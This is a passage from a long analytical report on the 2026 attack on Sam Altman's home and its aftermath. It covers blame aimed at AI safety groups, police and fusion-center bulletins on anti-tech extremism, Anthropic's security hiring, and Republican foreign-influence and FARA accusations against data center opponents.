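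Tan blamed a network of writers, donors and journalists. He estimated that donors had directed more than $1 billion to advocacy about AI extinction and argued that organizations funded this way have a financial interest in keeping people afraid. Little of that money reached PauseAI, which by its own account had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023.

Some of Tan's evidence is weaker than it looks. He writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known author on AI extinction, "called for airstrikes on data centers". Yudkowsky had proposed that governments should be willing to use force to uphold an international ban, which is very different from asking individuals to attack anything. Other quotations are harder to excuse. According to Tan, a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, said on camera that people should go to the labs and "burn them down", and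 a PauseAI leader said that an Anthropic researcher "deserves whatever is coming to her". Tan names neither speaker, but if he quotes them fairly, these remarks go well beyond predicting extinction.

Tan also objects to how Yudkowsky explained his opposition to violence. When asked why he did not attack data centers himself, Yudkowsky replied that it would not work. Tan thinks Yudkowsky needed to give a moral reason, not a strategic one. The objection is reasonable, because someone who rejects violence only as ineffective might reconsider if it seemed likely to succeed. But it does not apply to PauseAI, which called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for".

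Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, makes a more careful argument. She accepts that Elmore is "never advocating violence" but worries that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" may draw their own conclusions from apocalyptic claims. Someone who believes that extinction is close, and that a few well-known executives are causing it, could come to see killing one of them as self-defense. That person may take a group's rule against violence as a sign that the group doesn't take its own warnings seriously.

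Nearly everyone who hears the warnings will reject that conclusion. But the warnings now reach millions of people, so even a tiny fraction could include several attackers, and the people most at risk of accepting it are those least able to keep the claims in proportion. Weiss-Blatt also argues that advocates knew of the danger after the OpenAI lockdown. On this view, they share responsibility for the attack even though they never wanted it, because they continued as before despite knowing how some people might react.

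Several facts fit her argument. Tan quotes a January 2026 post in which Moreno-Gama called extinction by AI "nearly certain", and he had recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. People sympathetic to AI safety have also accepted part of her argument. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, suggested that the attack may have been a "foreseeable consequence" of how the movement had raised the alarm.

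Other facts complicate the accusation. Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was psychotic, and the AI industry gives much the same warnings. RealClearMarkets found that his writings borrowed the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Altman wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

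The argument also leaves open what the groups should do differently. They could stop insulting individual executives without changing their message. But someone who believes that AI may cause human extinction cannot leave that out without giving up the main point of their advocacy. Whether the warnings are worth some risk of inspiring violence depends largely on whether they are true, and the two sides already disagree about that.

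### How the groups and other advocates replied

PauseAI condemned the attack and said that trying to use it against the wider movement was "as opportunistic as it is wrong". It argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody "urging restraint". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

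The idea that joining a protest group calms angry people is the reverse of Weiss-Blatt's theory, and nobody has tested either one. Moreno-Gama found both PauseAI and Stop AI and, prosecutors say, still carried out an attack. But if other angry people joined a march and calmed down, it would not have made the news.

Elmore said she had been "really smeared with a connection to this event". The Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, also condemned the violence. Some X users answered Krishnan by pointing out that AI executives had predicted disasters too. At OpenAI itself, Jason Wolfe, who works on making AI models reflect human values, wrote that it was bad to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'". After reading Lehane's full remarks, he concluded that Lehane had acknowledged legitimate reasons to question AI.

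Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, distinguished groups that want to destroy technology by force from groups that want to regulate or pause it. "I think it's easy to conflate all of these groups," he told Goldman. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. He cited the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery.

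Lubrano's distinction is easy to apply to PauseAI. Stop AI is a slightly harder case because it breaks the law, but chaining a door to demand an end to AI development is still civil disobedience, not an attempt to destroy technology by force.

### What has happened to the groups since April 2026

The accusations came just as PauseAI US was about to lobby Congress. Elmore was traveling to Washington for the group's conference when the attack took place, and within days the group demonstrated at the Capitol and met congressional staff. The organizers had arranged meetings for at least 60 people. The participant who described the conference had worked on Yudkowsky and Soares's book and so was hardly neutral. This participant met staff from several Democratic offices and thought the talks had gone fairly well, but acknowledged that such staff are paid to be polite. The participant also mentioned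 cancellations but did not connect any of them with the attack.

PauseAI US did not obviously soften its language that week. Its trainers still urged volunteers to state their fears frankly, and Elmore's talk recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". The group was confident enough to set a target of 75 local groups by the end of the year, up from about 30.

The global organization shows better signs of growth. By its own count, it had national groups in more than 15 countries in mid-2026 and received about 200 volunteer applications a month. Without comparable monthly figures from before the attack, it is impossible to tell whether the publicity attracted people or put them off. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible. He thought the AI movement was "gaining visibility and leverage",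 but he was speaking only days after the attack.

PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026, and its British branch had funding only until the end of June, according to a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*. The firebombing might have deterred donors, but none is known to have said so. PauseAI had operated on a small budget since it began, which is enough to explain the shortage.

Stop AI clearly suffered more, but mainly because of what Kirchner, one of its leaders, had allegedly done, not because of a label. Goldman wrote that the group's "momentum unraveled" after he disappeared, and it lost both founders within a few months. The group continued to protest at AI companies' headquarters and joined a larger march in San Francisco in March 2026.

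In June a jury convicted one of its protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, over the padlocked door at OpenAI. The four offenses were unlawful assembly, refusing to disperse during a riot, interfering with a business, and trespassing to interfere with it, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". None of the charges mentioned terrorism, and the protest took place almost 14 months before the attack on Altman's home. The jurors may have heard about the firebombing, but there is no way to tell whether it affected them.

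Sizemore said that some Stop AI members felt anxious about being associated with the attack. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, feared that more violence would give a peaceful movement a bad name. Neither reported that anyone had quit, canceled a protest or stopped speaking. Such anxiety can be the start of a chilling effect, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it has silenced anyone.

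Changes in vetting are also hard to trace to the attack. Elmore said PauseAI already screened its volunteers and tightly controlled its messages. By mid-2026 the global organization listed association with violence among the main dangers to the movement and promised to publicly disown anyone who advocated violence. But in December 2025 it had already begun replacing its loose volunteer structure with professional staff and a formal charter. The Kirchner episode the month before could have influenced those changes, though an organization growing across so many countries would probably have needed them anyway.

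Discord banned Moreno-Gama for what it called "off-platform behavior" but did not ban PauseAI's server. FBI agents spent several hours at his home in Texas. The groups' known dealings with the authorities were mostly cooperative. Stop AI had warned the police about Kirchner, and PauseAI had stopped deleting messages that investigators might want. The groups would not necessarily know if officers were also watching lawful meetings or reading public forums. The Thomas Merton Center did not learn that the FBI had photographed its leafleting until more than three years later, after a records request.

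## US police and intelligence reports on anti-tech extremism

Police analysts were warning about attacks by opponents of AI at least four months before the firebombing of Altman's home. In reports meant only for other officials, they and federal agencies used a new threat category, anti-tech extremism, which covers violence against technology firms, their people and their sites. That definition does not cover PauseAI or a resident who objects to a data center, but the reports also covered town halls, photography and a critical video.

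### What NSPM-7 tells investigators to do

Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on September 25, 2025, about two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), attributes recent political violence to "sophisticated, organized campaigns" and assigns Joint Terrorism Task Forces, FBI-led teams of federal, state and local officers, to stop them. The task forces are to investigate people who recruit or radicalize others for political violence, as well as the funders, officers and employees of organizations that help those people commit crimes.

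The memorandum lists beliefs that it calls "common threads" behind the violence, including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender. It does not mention technology, AI or the environment. The investigations it orders concern crimes, so some critics go too far when they describe it as an order to target people for holding the listed beliefs. But it also tells the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations" and other signs shared by the organizations responsible, so that officers can spot potential violence early, and an officer who follows that instruction could easily start by looking at people's opinions.

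NSPM-7 also lists trespass and civil disorder as examples of "politically motivated terrorist acts," although the federal definition of domestic terrorism requires danger to human life. A jury convicted Stop AI's Wynd Kaufmyn of trespass and other offenses over a padlocked door. The memorandum did not turn that into terrorism, but it gives federal agents a reason to treat a similar protest as a terrorism matter. It is stricter about designating groups, since the attorney general may recommend only those whose members meet the statutory definition.

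The memorandum also gives local police a financial reason to look for domestic terrorism, because it makes it a "national priority area" and promises grants for detecting it. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent instructions for carrying out the memorandum to all federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies on December 4, 2025, according to the Council on Foundations. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argued that Trump was adding nonprofits, their donors and activists to his list of enemies within.

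Some local officers have adopted the memorandum's view of antifa. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reported that local police had accused a legal assistance group of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Senator Joseph McCarthy targeted the same group during the Red Scare.

### How fusion centers spread a warning

Most of the reports on anti-tech extremism came from fusion centers, the intelligence-sharing offices that opened across the country after the September 11 attacks. Their analysts read police reports, news stories and social media posts, and write bulletins for other agencies about possible threats.

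Fusion centers' bulletins can circulate well beyond the state that issued them. The technology news site 404 Media requested records from New Mexico's fusion center in 2026 and received bulletins from Colorado, New Jersey and Florida. One of the Florida centers was passing on a warning from Wisconsin. An officer who receives a bulletin this way sees the analysts' conclusion but may have no easy way to check the posts it is based on, and no judge has reviewed that conclusion.

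There are good reasons to share this kind of information. Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama drove from Texas to California to attack Altman, and a police department in either state might have seen only part of what he was planning. But *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) notes that fusion centers have also circulated warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines. Critics have long complained that the centers stop few terrorist plots and put many lawful protesters under suspicion.

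### The records WIRED obtained

On May 26, 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in WIRED on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers around the country. He has also broken several of the later stories on the subject. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, WIRED found that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" did not appear in any public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism. The most detailed summary of the documents is in *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*, from The New American, a right-wing magazine that is as hostile to data centers as many on the left are.

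| Who wrote it | Violence or crime it covered | Lawful activity it covered |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau | The case of Ziz LaSota, alleged leader of a group linked to several murders | Large protests, as a possible source of unrest and extremism |
| A Northern Virginia intelligence center | Attacks on data centers by anti-government extremists | Observation and photography |
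| Several other fusion centers | None mentioned in either summary | Town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centers |
| SITE, a private intelligence firm with police clients | A Discord user's call for attacks on technology executives and power plants | A video about a Meta data center's effects on its neighbors in Georgia |

The New York analysts forecast that upheaval caused by AI over the next five years might lead to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". That could happen, but it could also happen with protests about almost anything, and the forecast treats a large demonstration as a step toward terrorism.

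Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, so its police would be negligent if they never considered an attack on one. Analysts there listed suspicious behaviors ranging from "expressed/implied threat" and "attempted intrusion" to "photography". These closely match the standard categories that American police use for suspicious activity at any sensitive site, such as a dam or a railway. The Android Authority story *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) exaggerated when it joked that taking photos of a data center might make someone an extremist. Still, the photography category is a poor fit for sites in the middle of a political dispute, because a neighbor preparing for a zoning hearing might photograph the fence just as a burglar would.

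The town hall reports are harder to justify. Residents who complain to a budget committee are opposing a project by ordinary legal means, and neither summary mentions a threat that would explain the analysts' interest. Someone may have made one, since people have threatened local officials over data centers.

SITE's founder, Rita Katz, told WIRED that even trolling can reveal the mood of an online group with ties to real harm, and that the firm had seen a marked rise in online threats to sabotage data centers. This is a reasonable defense of reading a Discord server where someone has called for attacks on executives. It doesn't explain the scrutiny of the video by the progressive media group More Perfect Union. WIRED said the video did not advocate violence against anyone or anything.

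SITE sent its bulletins about the Discord server in January 2025, eight months before NSPM-7. The memorandum therefore cannot have created the interest in anti-tech violence, though it may have encouraged more interest. When Gizmodo asked about WIRED's findings, the FBI said that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and federal crimes.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Intercept published one of these documents in early June. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, had apparently produced it on December 4, 2025, the same day Bondi issued her instructions, so it was probably not a response to them. The passage on data centers, which named no author, took up about three pages of a 13-page bulletin marked "for official use only," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on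 social media suggest data centers could* (2026). An agency in Oregon seems to have written the next section.

Its main finding was that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers in the Philadelphia area. The center used that term for people ranging from white supremacists to anarchists. The analysts had "medium confidence" in the finding, which they based on news stories, a journal article, Department of Homeland Security reports and posts by unidentified internet users who seemed to be local.

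Some of the posts were alarming. One user "indicated a desire to 'burn down' data centers", and others on a local anti-capitalist blog and elsewhere discussed ways to disrupt them, including taking explosives to one. Police should look at posts like these, even though most people who write them never act on them. But the bulletin also cited a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the cited posts also included complaints about the environmental and economic effects of data centers.

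The analysts acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any data center near Philadelphia, but predicted that extremists "will likely escalate their targeting" of such sites. The bulletin identified no local attack or plot that would make further targeting an escalation.

They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The phrase is strange because First Amendment activity is legal by definition. The analysts may have meant actions such as blocking a gate, which they could have called trespass or obstruction. If they meant noisy but lawful protest, they were treating a constitutional right as a warning sign, much as the British guide did with school walkouts and sit-down protests.

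Either way, the indicator would be of little use. The bulletin identified three planned data centers in the region that might attract protests. Large industrial projects usually attract some opposition, so the indicator was likely to appear whether or not anyone was planning violence. An officer who took it seriously would see a peaceful march as evidence that the analysts were right.

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, declined to discuss the bulletin or say whether the monitoring was continuing. He said that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat protected speech as criminal. The Intercept therefore overstated what the police had conceded when it claimed in a headline that they admitted tracking First Amendment activity. The bulletin is still good evidence of surveillance, because it shows that analysts at a counterterrorism center read political posts about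 data centers, selected some, and sent them to police around the country. In 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologized for very similar state bulletins that listed opponents of gas drilling.

### Whether any report names an AI safety group

None of these documents is known to mention PauseAI or Stop AI. The closest connection is New York's interest in LaSota, whose followers are often called the Zizians. The group grew out of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, which overlaps with the AI safety movement, and Gizmodo describes its views on AI as extreme. But it never campaigned publicly for a pause in AI development, and New York's analysts had an obvious reason to study a group linked to several killings.

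The other reports concern people who threaten or criticize data centers, and most of those critics seem to be worried about water, electricity bills, noise and jobs. Timing may partly explain this focus. The Philadelphia bulletin appeared two weeks after OpenAI told staff to shelter in place because of Sam Kirchner's alleged threats, and analysts may have started work on it before then. Agencies probably wrote more about AI safety groups after the attack on Altman's home, when prosecutors said the suspect feared human extinction. Reporters have described only a small part of WIRED's 1,000 pages, so the two groups could also appear in the rest.

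The category of anti-tech extremism could affect PauseAI even if no analyst names the group. An officer who has read that anti-tech extremists want to stop AI, and then sees a flyer for a PauseAI march, has to know something about the movement to tell the marchers from the extremists.

### Attacks and threats since 2025

The analysts were right that some opponents of AI would turn to violence. On April 6, 2026, four days before the firebombing of Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Indianapolis city councilor Ron Gibson and left a note under the doormat that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a proposed data center in his district less than a week earlier. Two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun near Altman's property. It is unclear whether that incident had anything to do with AI.

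In November 2025, the Soufan Center, a security research organization, warned that online threats to sabotage data centers had multiplied over the previous year. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported in September that local officials across the country were facing threats over the sites. No agency appears to publish a national count, so it is difficult to say how fast the threats are increasing or how many were serious.

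Data centers also depend on the electricity grid, which extremists of several kinds have attacked for decades. One dataset records 163 physical attacks on the American grid in 2022, 77 percent more than the year before. Hardly any of these attacks can have been about AI, and neo-Nazis were behind many of the recent plots. But the attacks show that a determined person can do serious damage without breaking into a data center.

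Officials like Gibson may be in more danger than the executives. A company can hire bodyguards for its chief executive, but they don't protect a council member whose home address is in public records. The risk to local officials is probably the best argument for local intelligence work on the subject, because a small town's police may not know that people elsewhere have shot at officials over the same kind of project.

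### Why anger at AI is a poor warning sign

Only a few people are known to have attacked anyone because of AI, but many more dislike it. The New American cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans, or roughly 190 million adults, opposed having an AI data center built in their area. If 100 of them were planning attacks, far more than anyone has found, they would be fewer than one in a million. An analyst who treats opposition to data centers as a sign of danger will therefore be wrong almost every time. A threat against a named person or an attempt to buy explosives narrows the search much more.

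Mauro Lubrano, the lecturer who warned against confusing groups that want to pause AI with groups that want to destroy technology, reaches a similar conclusion from history. In his book on anti-technology extremism, he traces the violence from the Luddites to three modern currents:

- **Insurrectionary anarchists**, who see technology as a tool of the state and big business. Two Italian anarchists shot the head of a nuclear engineering company in the leg in 2012.
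- **Eco-extremists**, who attack technology in the name of wild nature. A Mexican group sent bombs to nanotechnology researchers.
- **Eco-fascists**, who combine hostility to modern industry with racism.

Lubrano argues that anti-tech extremists share some grievances with peaceful critics, including lost jobs, a loss of meaning and fear for humanity's future. Unlike those critics, the extremists believe that technological society is beyond reform and that people should therefore destroy it by force. PauseAI holds nearly the opposite belief, since it asks governments to make AI safe enough to continue.

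Other terrorism researchers doubt that future attackers will fit into Lubrano's three currents. They expect some to have little or no ideology, such as a worker who has lost a job to a machine or a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot. Because many people share responsibility for an AI system, someone with a grievance may find nobody obvious to blame and choose a visible target instead. The researchers also take fear of extinction seriously as a possible motive. An attacker could believe exactly what respected scientists say about the danger and decide that politics was too slow to prevent it.

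They also stress that skepticism about AI is not a marker of extremism. They warn that governments could make attacks more likely by putting AI safety groups or data center opponents under suspicion, because people become more willing to use violence when they think peaceful methods have failed. This is plausible, though most of the evidence comes from the history of the anti-nuclear movement and other protest movements. Their advice to analysts seems to conflict with this warning. They want analysts to track how people across the political spectrum talk about losing work and who is to blame for AI's harms. It is hard to see how a police agency could do that without collecting a great deal of lawful speech.

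Civil liberties lawyers object to the collection itself. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told WIRED that the reports continue a long tradition of agencies treating protest, or just strong opinions, as "precursors to violence". He called suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" because they often describe vague or innocent behavior and let officers see what they expect to see. He thinks anonymous forums are especially easy to misread because they are full of slang and in-jokes. The *Dune* references in the Philadelphia bulletin are an example.

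Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, went further and called the bulletin an effort "to demonize community opposition" to data centers. That is unlikely to have been its purpose, because the analysts had posts about arson and explosives to report, and they were writing for other police officers in a document they did not expect the public to see. Reynolds's criticism is stronger because it doesn't depend on the analysts' motives.

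### Anthropic's job advertisement

Companies have been watching activists as well. In September 2026 the news site Cybernews published Krištopaitytė's *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. The story was apparently based on an investigation that Boguslaw published a day earlier in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. Boguslaw relied mainly on a job advertisement from August and a podcast interview from 2025.

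Anthropic's advertisement for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats" listed activism among those threats, along with geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime and hostile states. A related advertisement for the head of the program, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, has almost the same list. It describes the security team's purpose as protecting the company's "people, facilities, and operations worldwide", and the duties include dealing with law enforcement "as appropriate".

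The claim that Anthropic was building a system to track anti-AI activists has less support. Neither list specifies what kind of activism the company meant. In the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations center, said an alert from Samdesk, a risk-detection company, had warned the team that a protest in a major city would start earlier than planned. The team then took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. In the quoted remarks, Ellison does not say what the protest was about or whether it had anything to do with Anthropic, and a company might want to avoid a crowd whatever its cause.

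Boguslaw also wrote that Anthropic was taking a "pre-crime" approach, a term from a Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) linked the term to the advertised job. None of the company's quoted statements use the term, but an Anthropic security manager had spoken of "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement", which is less sinister but still means acting before a crime happens.

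There is better evidence that Anthropic tracks individuals. The company told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows worrying behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process" to notice when someone is becoming more dangerous. It has also advertised for a specialist to search social media and the dark web for threats. The San Francisco Standard reported a case in which Anthropic alerted police to a user who had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had chief executive Dario Amodei "in his sights". The company would not give police the messages, citing its own policy. The man said he had been joking, and police did not arrest him.

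Most companies would report a message like that, particularly since the attack on Altman. But the police had to rely on Anthropic's summary of the conversation to judge whether the threat was real. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, which could face heavy liability if it didn't report a threat and someone died. He also thought AI companies would feel more pressure, as they became more hated, to report people who "shouldn't be targeted at all".

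Anthropic did not respond to The American Prospect's request for comment and has not publicly explained why activism was on the list. The most innocent explanation is that corporate security teams use "activism" for anything that might block an entrance or delay a trip. Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside the company's headquarters was activism in that sense. The list puts activism next to terrorism without calling it terrorism, but a newly hired analyst could still read it as an instruction to investigate activists, including those who have threatened nobody. The British sheet that put Greenpeace's logo in a counter-terrorism document has the same weakness.

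Private monitoring is also harder to uncover than police monitoring, because no one can use a public records request to find out whose name is in a company's files. Nor does the First Amendment limit it, since the amendment restricts only the government.

### Bulletins about critics of license plate cameras

Fusion centers took a similar approach to opponents of another technology in the summer of 2026. Flock Safety makes cameras that record license plates, and a project called DeFlock maps them. According to 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*, several centers warned police about DeFlock's "National Week of Action" in August. The event consisted of marches, information sessions and public meetings at which residents could ask their cities to cancel camera contracts. A bulletin from northern Florida noted that 11 cities in the state had signed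 up.

The bulletins also covered real crimes. People had destroyed or disabled a few dozen cameras, and some had posted instructional videos. Colorado's analysts wrote that vandals were using DeFlock's map to find their targets, and that a neo-Nazi group had tried to recruit people to sabotage cameras before losing interest. The map can help vandals, but it can also help residents who want to know where the cameras are before a council meeting.

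Will Freeman, who created DeFlock, said it had never called for vandalism and that other accounts had used its name without permission. Flock Safety condemned the vandalism but said it had seen "few reports" of it. The company had good reason to complain if the problem was serious, so its answer suggests that the bulletins overstated the danger.

One bulletin went beyond public events and reported that university police in Florida had stopped a driver in June and found a device that could locate Flock cameras. It described the driver as "actively involved in the DeFlock movement" and said the driver had written software for finding weaknesses in internet-connected devices. The quoted text mentions no charge. Of the known reports on opponents of a technology, this is the clearest example of one that singles out an individual for political involvement, though the police also had a practical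 reason to be curious about the device.

### Arrests, oversight and the industry's interest

None of these disclosures appears to have led to a lawsuit or congressional inquiry as of early December 2026. Responses to the earlier scandals took time. The Justice Department's inspector general, for example, reported on the FBI's surveillance of the Thomas Merton Center almost eight years after it happened.

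Police have arrested residents at public meetings about data centers, as Gliha and Freeman reported. No known evidence connects those arrests to the intelligence reports, and an official can have an angry speaker removed without having read a fusion center bulletin. But an officer who has read that "disruptive First Amendment activity" is a sign of violent extremism may be quicker to see danger in someone who refuses to give up the microphone. Evidence that officers had consulted such a bulletin before making an arrest would support a connection much more strongly than the arrests alone do.

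Opposition to data centers has not visibly weakened. By May 2026, the research project Data Center Watch had counted hundreds of groups opposing them in 42 states, and lawmakers in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause or restrict construction. Most of the people involved had probably never heard of the reports, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if the reports became better known.

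The AI industry could gain from the attention to threats. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported in November that industry groups had spent months pushing for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about Americans. The groups also wanted the government to classify AI as "critical infrastructure", like water and electricity. Boguslaw's September article named Americans for Responsible Innovation as a supporter of that classification and called it one of AI's boosters. But the organization generally campaigns for stronger safeguards on AI, and people might also support the classification because they worry about foreign spies or sabotage.

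The classification would probably give companies more access to government intelligence, and it could also affect protesters. Homeland security law counts crimes that could destroy critical infrastructure as terrorism, so it might then more easily cover serious sabotage at an empty data center, though a march outside the gates would remain legal.

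## Accusations of foreign influence and the fight over AI policy

In June 2026, while reporters were still publishing police bulletins on anti-tech extremism, Republicans in Congress began alleging that China was helping to fund or organize opposition to data centers. By September, President Donald Trump was warning "Traitors" and describing people who say AI will destroy the world as revolutionaries for an evil cause.

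Accusations of foreign influence allege disloyalty rather than terrorism, and the laws behind them concern undisclosed work for foreign interests. But they can affect lawful advocates similarly. A resident who opposes a data center because of electricity bills can come under suspicion for wanting the same outcome as anyone in Beijing who hopes to slow American AI. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) complained that officials saw opponents of data centers as dupes of Chinese spies or even as terrorists.

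### The letters and Trump's posts

Investors and officials made the accusation before Congress took it up. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed some of the local opposition on "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality backing a huge data center in Utah, claimed that two local organizations were working for the Chinese government, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

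Many of the politicians' later claims came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry. The report's author, Sam Lyman, had been an adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. Lyman had also helped the company Riot Platforms build a large data center in Texas, according to a podcast summary on Ground News, *The CCP's War on American AI*.

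The report came out on May 18. Over the next two months, Republicans made four requests to the administration.

| Date | Who asked | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Jason Smith, chair of the House Ways and Means Committee | The Treasury should remove the tax-exempt status of nonprofits that take Chinese money and oppose data centers |
| June 4 | Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two subcommittee chairs | The FBI and two White House advisers should brief the committee on foreign influence by June 18 |
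| June 10 | Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee | The Justice Department should investigate foreign efforts to manipulate policy and opinion on data centers |
| July 21 | Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans | The Justice Department should examine whether groups campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls need to register as foreign agents |

Smith made his request in an interview for NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties* and said of the opposition, "I absolutely believe it's sparked by foreign actors." Guthrie's committee was slightly more cautious. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* quotes it as citing evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns. Senator Tom Cotton acknowledged in his letter, published by his office as *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), that Americans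 had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

On September 14, Trump wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," and added that only China was happy about it. The post ended with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes this and several other posts, including one in which Trump said the government would use the criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD" actors. In October he called AI holdouts "THE ENEMY", according to the headline of *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the right-wing magazine The New American. The magazine objected that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights.

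Trump's posts matter more to AI safety groups than the letters do. The letters from Cotton and Gooden were about foreign money and named neither PauseAI nor Stop AI. But Trump's phrase "the people that say AI is going to destroy the World" identifies people by their beliefs, regardless of their funding. It describes most members of both groups and a number of prominent scientists.

### What the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires

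Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to combat foreign propaganda. The law allows Americans to work for foreign interests but requires many of them to disclose that work. An agent of a "foreign principal" who engages in political or certain other activities on its behalf in the United States must register with the Justice Department unless an exemption applies.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) defines its terms broadly. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company or a private individual. Political activities include trying to influence any section of the American public on government policy. A person can become an agent by acting at a foreign principal's "request", and Covington's *FARA* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that this can happen without a contract or payment. An American group that lobbied Congress about AI at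 the request of a sister organization in Europe might therefore have to register.

Sharing a foreign government's opinion does not make someone its agent. Someone who posts a Chinese newspaper's article about American electricity prices does not have to register as a foreign agent if nobody abroad asked for the post. A foreign grant may be evidence of a relationship that requires registration, but it does not prove that one exists.

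A willful violation carries up to five years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, and some lesser violations carry up to six months. The attorney general can also ask a court to order someone to register. Criminal cases were once rare. In a speech published as *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*, Hickey counted only seven between 1966 and 2016.

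A separate law, 18 U.S.C. 951, applies only to agents of foreign governments or officials, who must notify the attorney general before acting. It usually covers spying or other secret work and carries a maximum sentence of ten years, according to Cohen, Petersen and Burbage in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*.

In February 2025 the Justice Department narrowed the kinds of FARA violations it would prosecute as crimes. But that September, NSPM-7, Trump's memorandum on domestic terrorism, made nongovernmental organizations with close foreign ties an enforcement priority, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*. ICNL (2026) warns that FARA's vague wording and the small number of court decisions make it hard for nonprofits to know what they must do. A cautious charity might turn down a foreign grant or leave an international coalition.

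### The September notice

On September 16, two days after Trump wrote about traitors, the Justice Department issued a press release on the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, quotes the department's explanation that FARA and section 951 help stop foreign governments from using "covert funding, or other deceptive activities" to illegally influence public debate. The department acknowledged First Amendment protections but warned that it could prosecute American citizens as well as foreigners.

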